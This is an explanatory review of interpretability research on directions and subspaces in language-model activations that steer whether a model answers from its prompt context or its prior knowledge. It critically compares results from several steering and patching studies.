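# Low-dimensional subspaces controlling how far language models defer to their context

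## Context, prior knowledge and directions in a model's activations

A language model can take an answer from the text in its prompt or from what it learned in training. Usually the two agree, or only one of them has relevant information. They conflict in a prompt such as "The capital of France is London. What is the capital of France?", because the model learned in training that the capital is Paris. The model can give either answer, depending on the model, the passage and any accompanying instructions. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) used this example in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, where they searched for the part of the network that determines which source the model follows. They reported that a single dimension of the model's internal activations controls the choice.

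### Knowledge conflicts

The context is the information in the prompt, such as a passage, a retrieved document or an image. Prior knowledge is what the model learned in training and can use to answer without the context. Many papers call it parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numerical weights set during training. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) formalised the case in which the two contradict each other and named it a knowledge conflict. The term has since broadened, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also applies it to contradictions between two retrieved documents and to the different answers a model may give to two phrasings of one question. The work on directions concerns only conflicts between context and prior knowledge.

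A model's prior knowledge is whatever it answers without context, whether or not that answer is true. A model can give an answer once by luck, so a single response isn't enough to establish prior knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) credits a model with a piece of knowledge only if it gives the same answer across every variation of the prompt and rejects the alternatives. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept a question only if the model answered it correctly on its own and in four paraphrases, and then switched to the planted answer when given a conflicting passage. The switch confirms that the model can find the planted answer in the passage.

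Studies disagree on whether models favour their context or their memory by default. Longpre and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on memorised answers. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) compares that result with several later studies in which models mostly followed the retrieved documents. In another study it covers, models accepted a coherent passage when it was the only evidence, but leaned towards their memory when the prompt held evidence for both sides.

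No single source is always the right one for a model to follow. A model should follow a document from this morning over what it learned in training a year ago, but it should rely on its training if the document is misinformation and what it learned is correct. Models handle even the first case poorly. In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) tested them on facts that had changed since their training data ended. Smaller models rarely detected the conflict, while larger ones detected it but then failed to act on it in their answers. Minder and colleagues add a case in which a model should treat the same document both ways. A user pastes in a newspaper opinion piece and asks for its main argument, so the model should stick to the text. The user then asks what critics might object to, and the model has to draw on what it learned elsewhere, because the piece may present misleading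 claims as established fact.

Someone therefore has to specify which source the model should use. Minder and colleagues call this the intent and wrote it into the prompt, either as a sentence ("Ignore the context in answering the query") or as a number ("Context weight: 0"). The right answer to the question about France is Paris if the intent is to ignore the context, and London if it is to use it. The rest of the prompt stays the same, so an experimenter can compare two runs of one model that differ in almost nothing but the choice of source.

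### Layers, positions and patching

These experiments use three versions of a model. A base model has only been pretrained, meaning it has learned to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing. An instruct model is the base model after further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A fine-tuned model, here, is either of these after additional training on the conflict task. All three share the same architecture and pretraining, so researchers can use a vector from one in the others without converting it, but they have to test whether it has the same effect.

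A transformer, the type of network behind these models, splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and carries a vector for each token from layer to layer. The vector is a list of numbers, typically several thousand of them. Each layer computes something and adds the result, and the running total is called the residual stream. Lou and colleagues write one layer as two additions. For the token at position i,

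h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ), and then hᵢ(next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ).

The attention step, Attn, brings in information from the tokens up to and including position i. The MLP step, a small network inside the layer, works on position i alone. Because layers only add to the stream, anything an early layer or an experimenter puts there remains available to later layers, unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

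The model computes the first token of its answer from the vector at the last token of the prompt. The passage, the instruction and the question all come before that token, so attention must have moved the information needed for the answer to that position. Minder and colleagues intervene there, as do Lou and colleagues.

The basic intervention is activation patching, copying an activation from one run of the model into another to see what it changes. An experimenter runs the France prompt with the instruction to ignore the context and records the vector at the last token after, say, layer 16. The experimenter then runs the prompt with the instruction to use only the context, which would normally produce "London", and replaces the vector at the same place with the recorded one. If the answer changes to "Paris", the recorded vector contained something sufficient to change it.

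Copying the whole vector doesn't show which information in it mattered. It may have been the instruction to ignore the context, or just the word "Paris". Separating these possibilities requires copying only part of the vector.

A direction is a unit vector (a vector of length 1) in the space of activations, and a subspace is the set of all linear combinations of one or more directions. With a single direction, the subspace is a line through the origin. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode concepts along such directions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that the size of an activation's projection onto the direction reflects how strongly the concept is present. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in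 which some features lie approximately along directions, from a strong one, in which all or nearly all do. A search for a direction that separates "use the context" from "use prior knowledge" needs the weak version to hold for only that one feature. Even then, the fit is rough. The same paper notes that directions can drift from layer to layer and that different features' directions are rarely quite perpendicular, so a push along one may disturb another.

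### Steering along a direction

Steering means changing an activation along a chosen direction while the model runs, to change the model's behaviour. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out that steering differs from further training because it leaves the weights unchanged. There are two common ways to steer a model.

One way to steer a model is to add a vector to its activations. Lou and colleagues replace the activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction (not necessarily of length 1) and the number α sets the strength and sign of the change. With their choice of v, a positive α pushes the model towards prior knowledge and a negative α pushes it towards the context.

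The other way, which Minder and colleagues use, is to replace the activation's coordinate along a unit vector u and leave the rest of the activation untouched. This takes a little linear algebra. The coordinate of h along u is the dot product u·h. The matrix P = uuᵀ projects onto the line through u: applied to h, it gives Ph = (u·h)u, the part of h that lies along u. What remains, (I − P)h, is perpendicular to u and holds all the other information in the activation (I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is). To set the coordinate to a chosen value c, keep the remainder and put in a new part along u:

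h̃ = (I − P)h + cu.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses three to keep the arithmetic simple. Let u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let h = (2, 1, 5). The coordinate of h along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2. The part of h along u is 2u = (1.2, 1.6, 0), and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6, 5). Setting the coordinate to −6 means adding −6u = (−3.6, −4.8, 0) to that remainder, which gives (−2.8, −5.4, 5). The third entry is still 5 because the third entry of u is 0.

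Adding −6u to the original h, rather than replacing its coordinate along u with −6, gives (−1.6, −3.8, 5). This vector's coordinate along u is −4, because the original coordinate was 2. Whether the difference matters depends on how much the starting coordinates vary between prompts. If another prompt started at 9, adding −6u would leave it at 3, which is still positive, whereas replacement would put both prompts at exactly −6. Addition shifts every prompt by the same amount and so keeps the differences between them, while replacement discards whatever the model had computed along u. Replacement is equivalent to adding a multiple of u that depends on the prompt, since h̃ = h + (c − u·h)u. In the example, it adds −8u.

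The −6 is the value Minder and colleagues chose for prior knowledge in Llama-3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, after trying values on a validation set. They chose +6 for the context. The sign is arbitrary, since u and −u span the same line and a search may find either. For Mistral-v0.3 7B the signs were reversed, with 5 for prior knowledge and −5 for the context, and for Gemma-2 9B the values were −100 and 150. A coordinate of 6 therefore has a strong effect in one model but may have almost none in another.

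### Finding the direction

The cheapest method is to subtract averages. Lou and colleagues ran the model on each question by itself and again with a conflicting passage in front of it, took the activation at the last token of each prompt, and averaged the two sets separately. Their direction is

v = (mean activation for the question alone) − (mean activation with the conflicting passage).

They call it the knowledge-selection direction. It points from the model's average activation on prompts with a conflicting passage to its average activation on the bare questions, which it must answer from memory. This definition gives α a natural scale, since steering at α = 1 moves the first average exactly onto the second.

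A difference of means captures every systematic difference between two sets of activations, including those with no bearing on the answer. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this as contamination by factors that happen to co-occur with the target concept in the data. The pairs that Lou and colleagues used could have this problem because only one prompt in each pair contains a passage. The prompts therefore differ in length and in whether there is something to read, as well as in whether there is a conflict.

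Minder and colleagues instead train u, and build the activation swap into the training. They take two prompts with the same passage and the same question but opposite intents, and call one the source and the other the target. Write g for the source's activation at the last token after a chosen layer, and h for the target's. They rebuild the target's activation as

(I − P)h + Pg,

which is the target's own activation except for its coordinate along u, now borrowed from the source. With the numbers from before, suppose that g = (−3, −4, 7). Its coordinate along u is −5, so the rebuilt activation is (0.8, −0.6, 5) + (−3, −4, 0) = (−2.2, −4.6, 5). The third entry is still the target's 5 and not the source's 7. The model then finishes the run from there.

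An arbitrary u will do little, so they train it, with the model's weights frozen, to make the target run end in the source's answer. Training minimises the average of −log p(source's answer | target prompt, with the swap) over pairs that go in both directions, from prior knowledge to context and back. They used an instruct model that they had already fine-tuned on the task, and trained u only on examples that the model answered correctly under both intents. The line through the trained u is the context-versus-prior subspace. With this subspace, they no longer need a source prompt, because they can delete the instruction from the prompt and set the coordinate by hand.

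The two prompts in each pair differ only in the stated intent, so the instruction can explain the result but the presence of a passage cannot. Of the two methods, averaging finds a direction along which activations differ, and only steering will show whether moving along it changes any answers. Training selects for an effect on the answers from the start, so success on the training pairs proves little, and the result has to be tested on prompts, datasets or models that were not used in training.

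### Pair accuracy

Minder and colleagues score models by pair accuracy, the share of questions for which a model gives the context's answer when the intent is to follow the context and the prior answer when the intent is to follow prior knowledge. The question and context are the same under both intents, and a question counts as 0 if the model gets only one of the two right.

Pair accuracy is stricter than ordinary accuracy because it counts a question only if the model answers it correctly under both intents. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right under one intent and 70 under the other. Its ordinary accuracy, averaged over the two, is 75%. Its pair accuracy is at most 70%, because at most 70 questions can be right under both intents. It is at least 50%, because the 20 failures under one intent and the 30 under the other affect at most 50 questions. Within that range, pair accuracy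 is higher when more of the failures fall on the same questions.

A model that always follows the context is right under one intent and wrong under the other. Its ordinary accuracy is 50%, which might pass for partial success, but its pair accuracy is zero. A model that chose randomly between the two answers on every prompt would have a pair accuracy of 25%. It is appropriate for the first model to score lower, because pair accuracy is meant to detect whether something switches the model between its sources, and a model that always follows the context never switches.

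For a steered model, the prompt omits the instruction and the coordinate along u replaces it. The question about France counts as correct only if the model answers "London" with the coordinate at 6 and "Paris" with the coordinate at −6. Lou and colleagues instead report the share of responses that contain only the prior answer and, separately, the share that contain only the context's answer. A model can score well on either measure by strongly favoring one source, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the pair accuracies of Minder and colleagues.

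## The view that the direction expresses a preference for one source of knowledge

Minder and colleagues could learn their subspace only with a fine-tuned model and a prompt that states which source to use. Lou and colleagues use instruct models without further fine-tuning and don't tell them which source to use. They find a direction by comparing each question on its own with the same question after a conflicting passage. They interpret this direction as a preference for one source of knowledge. On this view, moving an activation along it makes the model favour either the information in the prompt or its stored knowledge, whatever the subject. One can accept their steering results, which show that the vector changes answers, and still doubt this broader interpretation.

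### From paired prompts to a steering vector

The test questions were filtered less strictly than the questions used to find the direction. The model had to answer each test question correctly without the passage, but it did not have to switch to the passage's answer when given the passage, so unsteered models still give their prior answer on many of these questions.

Every layer yields its own version of v, so Lou and colleagues have to pick one. At each layer they take the mean activation for the bare questions, a, and the mean activation with the conflicting passages, b, and compute the cosine similarity

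s = (a·b) / (‖a‖‖b‖),

which is 1 when the two point the same way and falls as the angle between them widens. They steer at the layer where s is lowest. They skip the final layer when the gap there merely reflects an answer the model has already settled on. This gave layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, and layer 21 in Qwen3-8B. The edit itself is the h + αv described earlier, at one layer and one token.

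The angle matters because the model rescales the residual stream to a fixed length before scoring possible next tokens, so stretching or shrinking a vector without turning it leaves the scores unchanged. In *Simulated Adoption*, Zhang and Lin (2026) examined cases in which a model knew the answer to an exam question but switched to a false one that the prompt asserted. The correct answer's score fell sharply, while the activation's length hardly changed. The ratio of old length to new was 0.978 in Llama-3.1-8B, 1.01 in Qwen-3-4B and 1.06 in GLM-4-9B, so the context had mostly turned the activation. The change was also nearly perpendicular to the vector that scores the correct answer, with cosines between −0.06 and −0.15. Direct cancellation would have given a cosine near −1.

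This supports looking at angles, but Zhang and Lin measured the angle between the change in an activation and the vector for a single answer, whereas Lou and colleagues measure the angle between two averages. The angle between the averages can widen simply because one set of prompts contains passages, and it may do so somewhere other than where the model chooses between sources.

Lou and colleagues checked their choice by steering at each layer, and layers with a wider angle generally steered better. Other groups found roughly the same range of layers using different methods. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, trained probes (simple classifiers that read activations) to tell conflicting passages from agreeing ones. The probes did best in the middle layers, where steering also worked best. *REAL*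 (2025) ranked layers by how well a trained readout performed, and found layers 5 and 11 to 16 of Llama3-8B useful for steering.

It is less settled where within the layer to edit. Lou and colleagues edit the stream after the MLP step and write that editing it between attention and the MLP generally works less well, but their results are mixed. Across four models and two steering directions, the later point works better in four comparisons, the earlier point works better in three, and one is a tie. For Gemma, moving to the earlier point cuts the rate of prior answers from 80.9% to 33.8%, while for Mistral it raises the rate of context answers from 60.2% to 71.1%.

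### Results on four instruct models

The main test uses NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose passages contain a substitute for the true answer. In one passage, the fourth season of the television series Chicago Fire has 775 episodes. Lou and colleagues search the first 256 generated tokens for both answers, and use validation data to choose one value of α for each direction. The table gives the percentage of responses that contain only the prior answer or only the context's answer, without steering and with steering towards that source.

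| Model | Prior: unsteered | Prior: Minder and colleagues | Prior: Lou and colleagues | Context: unsteered | Context: Minder and colleagues | Context: Lou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 | 53.5 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 | 50.8 | 54.6 | 36.7 | 46.1 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8 | 58.6 | 80.9 | 52.6 | 60.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 42.2 | 52.1 | 59.0 | 45.8 | 54.6 | 60.2 |

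Steering with v raised every rate, but Gemma's rate of answering from prior knowledge rose by 48.1 percentage points, while Llama's rate of answering from the context rose by only 6.1. On MacNoise, a second dataset built from altered retrieved passages, the gains ranged from 3.7 to 31.4 points when steering towards prior knowledge and from 5.5 to 15.2 points when steering towards the context.

As a control, Lou and colleagues steered with a "random split" direction at the same α, averaged over ten random seeds. This never changed any rate by more than 1.5 points. The name suggests that they divided the prompts at random and subtracted one group's average from the other's. Those averages would be nearly equal, so their difference would be a short vector that barely moved the activation at the same α, unless they rescaled it. A random vector of the same length as v would be a harder test.

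Asked who designed the Earth Day flag, Llama first repeats the passage's answer, Andreas Vesalius. With a moderate push towards prior knowledge, it names both Vesalius and John McConnell, and with a stronger push, only McConnell. Lou and colleagues take such sequences as a sign that each response shifts gradually from one source to the other. But some intermediate outputs look more like a decision between the two. One output about the Ninja Turtles reads, "The first comic was published in 1984, not 1999." This response gives the model's own answer and rejects the passage's, but the scoring counts it as "both" because it contains both dates. The measured rates may therefore understate how often steering succeeds. Steering also fails on some items. Asked which continent George V Coast belongs to, a model kept following the passage and answering "Africa" even at α = 3, although it had answered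 "Antarctica" without the passage.

### Comparison with other steering methods

Lou and colleagues' direction did better than the baseline from Minder and colleagues in every column, on both datasets. The margin was small for Llama and large for Gemma's prior answers, 80.9% against 58.6%. This comparison is hard to interpret because Lou and colleagues report that they fine-tuned no models, whereas Minder and colleagues learned their subspace in a fine-tuned model. The baseline must be either a subspace taken from the earlier work or one trained without fine-tuning the model first. For Qwen3-8B, it must have been trained without fine-tuning, because Minder and colleagues did not study that model. The baseline may well be weaker than the original method.

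The results against the other baselines are closer than the bold type suggests. Lou and colleagues bold the best method in each of sixteen columns (four models, two datasets, two directions of steering), and they bold their own in ten. One of the ten is a mistake. Their method scores 55.5% for Llama's context answers on NQ-Swap, but two baselines score higher. *ContextFocus* (Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026), an activation-steering method designed to make models more faithful to retrieved text, scores 56.8%, and the method from *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores 57.2%. Lou and colleagues' method is therefore best in at most nine of the sixteen columns.

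SpARE, Zhao and colleagues' method, leads in four of the others. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Zhao and colleagues pick the features whose activity best predicts which source the model follows. They then subtract the features that go with the unwanted source and add those that go with the wanted one, by amounts that depend on the prompt. When they applied the same edit to every prompt, most of the effect disappeared. This is in tension with Lou and colleagues' result, since they succeeded by adding one fixed vector to every prompt.

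The two papers also report very different results for SpARE. Zhao and colleagues report that it raised Llama3-8B's context answers on NQ-Swap from 42.7% to 77.7%. In the comparison by Lou and colleagues, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised them from 49.4% to 52.7%. The setups differ in several ways. Zhao and colleagues put three worked examples in the prompt, score by exact match and steer at four layers of the model. Even so, the gap between gains of 35 and 3.3 points means that the ranking of methods depends heavily on how researchers implement and test each one. The ranking is therefore weaker evidence for the preference view than the gains over the unsteered model from one vector at one layer.

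### More evidence and harder questions

If the direction controls a preference, it should still work when the prompt contains more evidence for one source's answer. Lou and colleagues tested this on Llama by supplying one, two, four or eight contexts that supported the false answer. Without steering, the model gave its prior answer 33.7% of the time with one context and 17.1% with eight. With steering, the rate fell only from 56.8% to 47.9%, so the gain from steering grew from 23.1 to 30.8 points. The steered model gave its prior answer more often with eight contexts against it than the unsteered model did with one.

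By contrast, steering towards the context added 6.1 points with one context, 3.9 with two, 0.6 with four and 1.3 with eight. With eight contexts, the unsteered model gave only the context's answer in 73.5% of cases, so there was still room to improve. Perhaps the additional contexts had already pushed the activation about as far along v as was useful, and the remaining failures had some other cause. Measuring the coordinate along v as the number of contexts increases would test this.

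They also sorted the questions by difficulty. On hard questions, the unsteered model gave its prior answer only 12.4% of the time, and steering raised this to 49.8%. On easy questions, steering raised the rate from 42.6% to 62.4%. This is some of the better evidence for the preference view. The model could answer the hard questions without a passage, so it had the knowledge, but it seems to have deferred readily to passages that contradicted it. Steering often recovered the prior answer without supplying any facts.

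In the context half of this test, the rates after steering are 56.2% for easy, 57.3% for medium and 74.3% for hard questions. The overall rate for the same model and dataset is 55.5%, which cannot be an average of these three rates because it is lower than all of them. The breakdown must come from different items or a different α, so it is safer to compare the difficulty levels with one another than with the main results.

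### How much of the direction records the presence of a passage

To check that v reflects more than the presence of a passage, Lou and colleagues built two more directions in the same way, but without a conflict between the passage and the model's own answer. For the first, they subtracted the average activation with an aligned passage, which supports that answer. For the second, they used an irrelevant passage, taken from the next item in the dataset. They tested all three directions on MacNoise and three other datasets: ParaConflict, which has synthetic passages written around a false fact; CounterFact, which inserts a false fact in a short phrase; and MemoTrap, which asks for an unexpected ending to a familiar saying. The figures are percentages of answers from the intended source.

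| Dataset and steering target | Unsteered | Conflicting passage | Aligned passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict, prior | 15.9 | 86.5 | 72.6 | 74.0 |
| MacNoise, prior | 46.2 | 73.5 | 67.1 | 62.1 |
| MemoTrap, prior | 67.1 | 84.1 | 71.7 | 75.3 |
| CounterFact, prior | 36.0 | 54.4 | 46.1 | 49.1 |
| ParaConflict, context | 81.7 | 96.5 | 84.4 | 83.2 |
| MacNoise, context | 27.4 | 44.5 | 31.2 | 34.0 |
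| MemoTrap, context | 29.7 | 57.0 | 49.9 | 47.5 |
| CounterFact, context | 60.8 | 64.1 | 57.6 | 55.1 |

The direction built from conflicting passages performs best in every row of the table, and Lou and colleagues conclude that it captures more than general sensitivity to context. That seems right, but its advantage over the two control directions, neither of which came from prompts with a conflict, depends on whether they steer towards prior knowledge or towards the context. When steering towards prior knowledge on ParaConflict, the main direction adds 70.6 points and the controls add 56.7 and 58.1, about four fifths as much. When steering towards the context on the same dataset, the main direction adds 14.8 points and the controls add only 2.7 and 1.5. On CounterFact, using the controls to steer towards the context makes the model follow it less.

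The way v is built may explain the asymmetry. Since v points towards the average activation without a passage, steering towards prior knowledge may work partly by making the model behave as though the passage were missing, and any contrast between prompts with and without a passage could do that. The same mechanism can't make a model rely more on a passage that is already in its prompt. If v contains something specific to choosing between sources, it should show when steering towards the context, and it does on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, MemoTrap, the controls get between 65% and 74% of the gain towards the context, but its prompts contain no passage, only an instruction about the last word.

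The cosines between the directions also suggest a large shared component. The main direction has a cosine of 0.899 with the aligned-passage direction and 0.879 with the irrelevant-passage one. (The paper gives the range as 0.875 to 0.899, but 0.875 is the cosine between the two controls.) Some similarity is inevitable because all three directions start from the same average over bare questions. If the four averages were all equally far apart, each pair of directions would have a cosine of 0.5, but the measured values are much higher. The three cosines imply that about 84% of the main direction's squared length lies in the plane of the two control directions, leaving about 16% that the controls don't account for.

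A small component can have a large effect on the output, so the 16% doesn't mean that conflict accounts for 16% of the effect. Removing the shared part and steering with the rest would test how much conflict contributes. Subtracting the average with a conflicting passage from the average with an aligned one would come close to this, since both prompts would contain a relevant passage. Lou and colleagues list this contrast in their appendix but report no steering result for it.

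Other studies have found usable directions or features by comparing prompts that contain the same kind of text. Minder and colleagues vary only the stated intent. Zhao and colleagues use only prompts with a conflicting passage and group them by the model's answer. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) vary the authority of a claim, comparing "The grass is definitely purple" with an unverified rumour that it is. They estimate their direction from prompts in which the claim is true, so that context and memory don't conflict, and then steer the model on prompts in which the claim is false. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the direction on the rumour prompts raised the share of answers that followed the context from 14% to 76%, and subtracting it on the confident prompts lowered the share from 90% to 6%. A random vector of the same length had a smaller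 effect.

These results make it likely that models represent something about how far to rely on the prompt, beyond whether it contains anything to read, but they don't show that v is that representation. Lou and colleagues used the subspace of Minder and colleagues as a baseline but don't report the cosine between v and that subspace. The experiment by Shih and colleagues also complicates the claim that conflict is what matters, because they derived their direction without using conflicts and it still works on them.

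### A preference that helps where nothing conflicts

Lou and colleagues conclude that their direction captures a general preference for external knowledge. Steering with it also improves scores on question answering from retrieved documents, memory for long conversations and rule following, tasks in which the model often has no competing answer from prior knowledge. Yet they also argue, from the weaker controls, that the direction's effect reflects competition between sources.

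The two claims are in tension. A model that overlooks a date in an old conversation has failed to find something in its context, and it usually has no conflicting date in memory. If steering helps it find the date, the likely cause is more attention to the supplied text in general, which is the context sensitivity that Lou and colleagues wanted to distinguish from their direction. Both claims could still be true of v if it combines a large component for using the prompt with a smaller one for preferring the prompt over memory. The larger component would then account for most of the improvement on the conversation tasks, and "preference for one source" would describe that improvement poorly.

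The published examples from these tasks raise another difficulty. Asked about the 2013 Wimbledon men's singles title, the unsteered model correctly answers Andy Murray, while the steered model follows the false passages in the prompt and answers Dominic Thiem. The paper lists this change at α = 1.5, and every other example from these tasks also has a positive α. By the paper's definition, a positive α moves the model towards prior knowledge. Either the sign convention changed for this part of the work, or the steering had an effect that the preference view does not predict.

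Testing the aligned-passage and irrelevant-passage directions on the same tasks would show which component is responsible for the improvement. If they helped as much as v, it would have little to do with conflict. Lou and colleagues compare v with a random split and three rival methods on these tasks, but not with either of those directions.

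## The view that one direction steers the choice without being its mechanism

Lou and colleagues call their direction a useful axis for controlling which source a model selects, rather than a complete mechanism for that choice. They allow that attention heads, MLP features and the process that picks output tokens may all play a part. Minder and colleagues go further and suggest that a single fundamental subspace underlies the choice.

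Steering shows that changing the model's coordinate along a direction changes its answer. For the direction to be the mechanism, the model would also have to set that coordinate itself on ordinary prompts, and its later layers would have to use that coordinate, rather than something else, to determine the answer. A direction could steer the answer without meeting either of these conditions.

### One dimension or two

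Minder and colleagues studied only conflicts, where the model has to pick one source, but many questions don't require that choice. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, give the example of a passage stating that a café is a popular place for lunch and that guests at a potluck party bring their own food to share. The question is which option saves money. The passage doesn't mention cost, so the model has to add its own knowledge about eating out.

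They distinguish five cases. The two sources can support each other, complement each other or conflict, the passage can be irrelevant, or the sources can agree on an answer that the model then fails to give. One dimension, they argue, can't separate the contributions of context and prior knowledge across all of these. They use two perpendicular unit vectors instead, u_c for context and u_p for prior knowledge, and split an activation into three parts:

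h = (I − P)h + (u_c·h)u_c + (u_p·h)u_p, with P = u_c u_cᵀ + u_p u_pᵀ.

To learn u_p, they start from a run with a neutral instruction ("Consider the context in answering the query"). They replace only the coordinate along u_p with its value from a run where the model is told to ignore the context, and train u_p until the model gives its prior answer. They learn u_c the same way, using runs where the model is told to consider only the context. They then measure each source's contribution by the absolute value of its coordinate.

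Their theoretical argument supposes that an activation contains an amount c along u_c and an amount p along u_p. A single vector v measures only the sum c(v·u_c) + p(v·u_p), and infinitely many pairs (c, p) give the same sum. For example, if v = (u_c − u_p)/√2, then c = 3 and p = 1 give √2, and so do c = 7 and p = 5. The measurement shows that the contribution from context is larger by 2, but not whether both contributions are weak or strong.

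This is correct, but it holds for any two quantities in any network, so it can't show how language models choose. Picking one of two sources requires only information about which is stronger. The theorem would count against a one-dimensional choice only if the model's behaviour also depended on the strength of each source separately, for instance if it merged the sources when both were strong.

The experiments cover instruct versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B. Two of the datasets, BaseFakepedia and MultihopFakepedia, contain counterfactual passages and were also used by Minder and colleagues. The other two, StrategyQA and OpenBookQA, rely more on common sense and have more passages that support the model's own answer. When Islam and colleagues projected activations onto a one-dimensional subspace, the five cases overlapped and their averages lay near zero. They take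 this as a failure of the single dimension. But when the context and the model's own knowledge agree, there is no choice between them, so a coordinate for that choice need not distinguish these questions from the others. An average near zero could also arise if the model followed the context in some conflicts and its own knowledge in others.

Islam and colleagues also argue for two dimensions on the grounds that two explain nearly all the variance in the activations of the answer tokens. That variance includes everything that differs between answers, not just their source. The measure also exaggerates how concentrated the variance is. With the activations as the rows of a matrix H, the paper defines explained variance by squaring the singular values of HHᵀ, which are already the squares of the singular values of H. If H had singular values 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the usual calculation would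 attribute 13/17 of the variance, or 76%, to the top two dimensions, while the paper's formula would attribute 97/101, or 96%. Islam and colleagues reject principal component analysis as a baseline because the directions of greatest variance need not be the directions for knowledge, and the same objection applies to using variance to decide how many directions there are.

Steering with the two directions works well. Without any instruction about sources in the prompt, the steered models gave the same answer as the instructed ones in 83% to 96% of cases, depending on the model, dataset and instruction. This measure is more lenient than pair accuracy, because on questions where the sources agree, the right answer is the same under every instruction. The paper reports no single-dimension steering result for comparison. The settings were p = 2.50 and c = 1.95 for prior knowledge, p = 2.00 and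 c = 2.50 for context, and 2.50 for both when the model was to consider both sources. The difference p − c is 0.55, −0.50 and 0 respectively, so one number is enough to distinguish the three settings.

A small check in the appendix is better evidence for a second dimension. Islam and colleagues varied how much of the passage the model could read and recorded both coordinates.

| Passage supplied | Prior coordinate | Context coordinate | Difference |
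|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| First 50 tokens | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Whole passage | 0.85 | 0.87 | −0.02 |

Both coordinates rise a lot from the partial passage to the whole one, while the difference between them barely changes. A single coordinate for the difference would miss this rise. Activations therefore seem to hold separate information about the two sources, but this doesn't show that the model uses both when it chooses between them.

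Islam and colleagues also applied the two directions to hallucinations, which they define as statements that the supplied documents don't support. Prior knowledge had an average share of 0.54 in responses with hallucinations and 0.51 in those without, a modest gap for what the abstract describes as strong alignment. They then steered 450 Llama responses towards the values typical of faithful ones. The number with hallucinations fell from 243 to 202 when they set the prior coordinate, to 221 when they set the context coordinate, and to 193 when they set both. The paper reports p-values from Fisher's exact test of below 0.0001, 0.048 and below 0.0001 respectively, but a two-sided test on those counts gives about 0.008, 0.16 and 0.001. The effect of the prior coordinate is still statistically significant with these corrected values, but the effect of the context coordinate alone could easily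 be chance.

An earlier method by Sun and colleagues reduced hallucinations more without using this subspace. Islam and colleagues conclude that their prior direction is neither the only cause of hallucination nor a complete one. Adding a second dimension to a control axis therefore doesn't make it a full mechanism.

### Attention heads that change sides

Each layer's attention step has several heads, which work in parallel and bring in different information from earlier tokens. Jin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that some heads promote the context's answer and others the prior answer, so that removing one kind would settle the conflict. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that many heads promote both kinds of answer.

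They worked mainly with Gemma-2b and questions about capital cities. Some prompts had no conflict, some stated a false capital in one sentence, and others supported the false capital with a coherent paragraph. They set the output of one component at a time to zero and measured the change in the probability of each answer. None of the 26 layers raised the probability of the prior answer on all three kinds of prompt when the whole layer was removed. Removing only the MLP did so in one layer, and removing only the attention step did so in six.

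Single heads were just as inconsistent. Removing head 3 of layer 9 raised the probability of the context's answer by 0.13 when the conflicting context was a single sentence, so the head had been suppressing that answer. When the context was a coherent paragraph, removing the same head lowered the probability by 0.17. The effects of two of the four most influential heads reversed in this way.

Useful interventions also interfered with one another. With coherent paragraphs, the original model gave the prior answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the best head raised this to 0.12 and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that a change to an early head alters the input to later heads, which then behave differently.

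Their steering method, JuICE, tries to avoid this. It uses four examples to find the heads whose effect doesn't reverse between kinds of conflict, and keeps only those, typically about five. The model then runs twice on each prompt. The first run records those heads' normal outputs, and the second adds scaled copies of them, so the size of each addition isn't affected by the others.

### Features spread over several layers

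SpARE, Zhao and colleagues' method, steers with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Each feature is a fixed vector whose strength varies from prompt to prompt. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes the simplest way to steer with such features, which is to choose a strength for one feature's vector and so, again, steer along one direction.

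SpARE changes many features at once, though only a tiny fraction of the dictionary (less than 0.05% for Gemma-2-9B across six layers). The size of the edit depends on how active each feature already is. SpARE never subtracts more of an unwanted feature than is present, and it raises a wanted feature only up to that feature's average on prompts where the model followed the wanted source.

Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing the whole activation with the edited sum of features. Accuracy fell almost to zero, because the autoencoder's approximation loses information the model uses. SpARE therefore adds only the change to the original activation. The features can steer the model, but they can't replace everything it computes at those layers.

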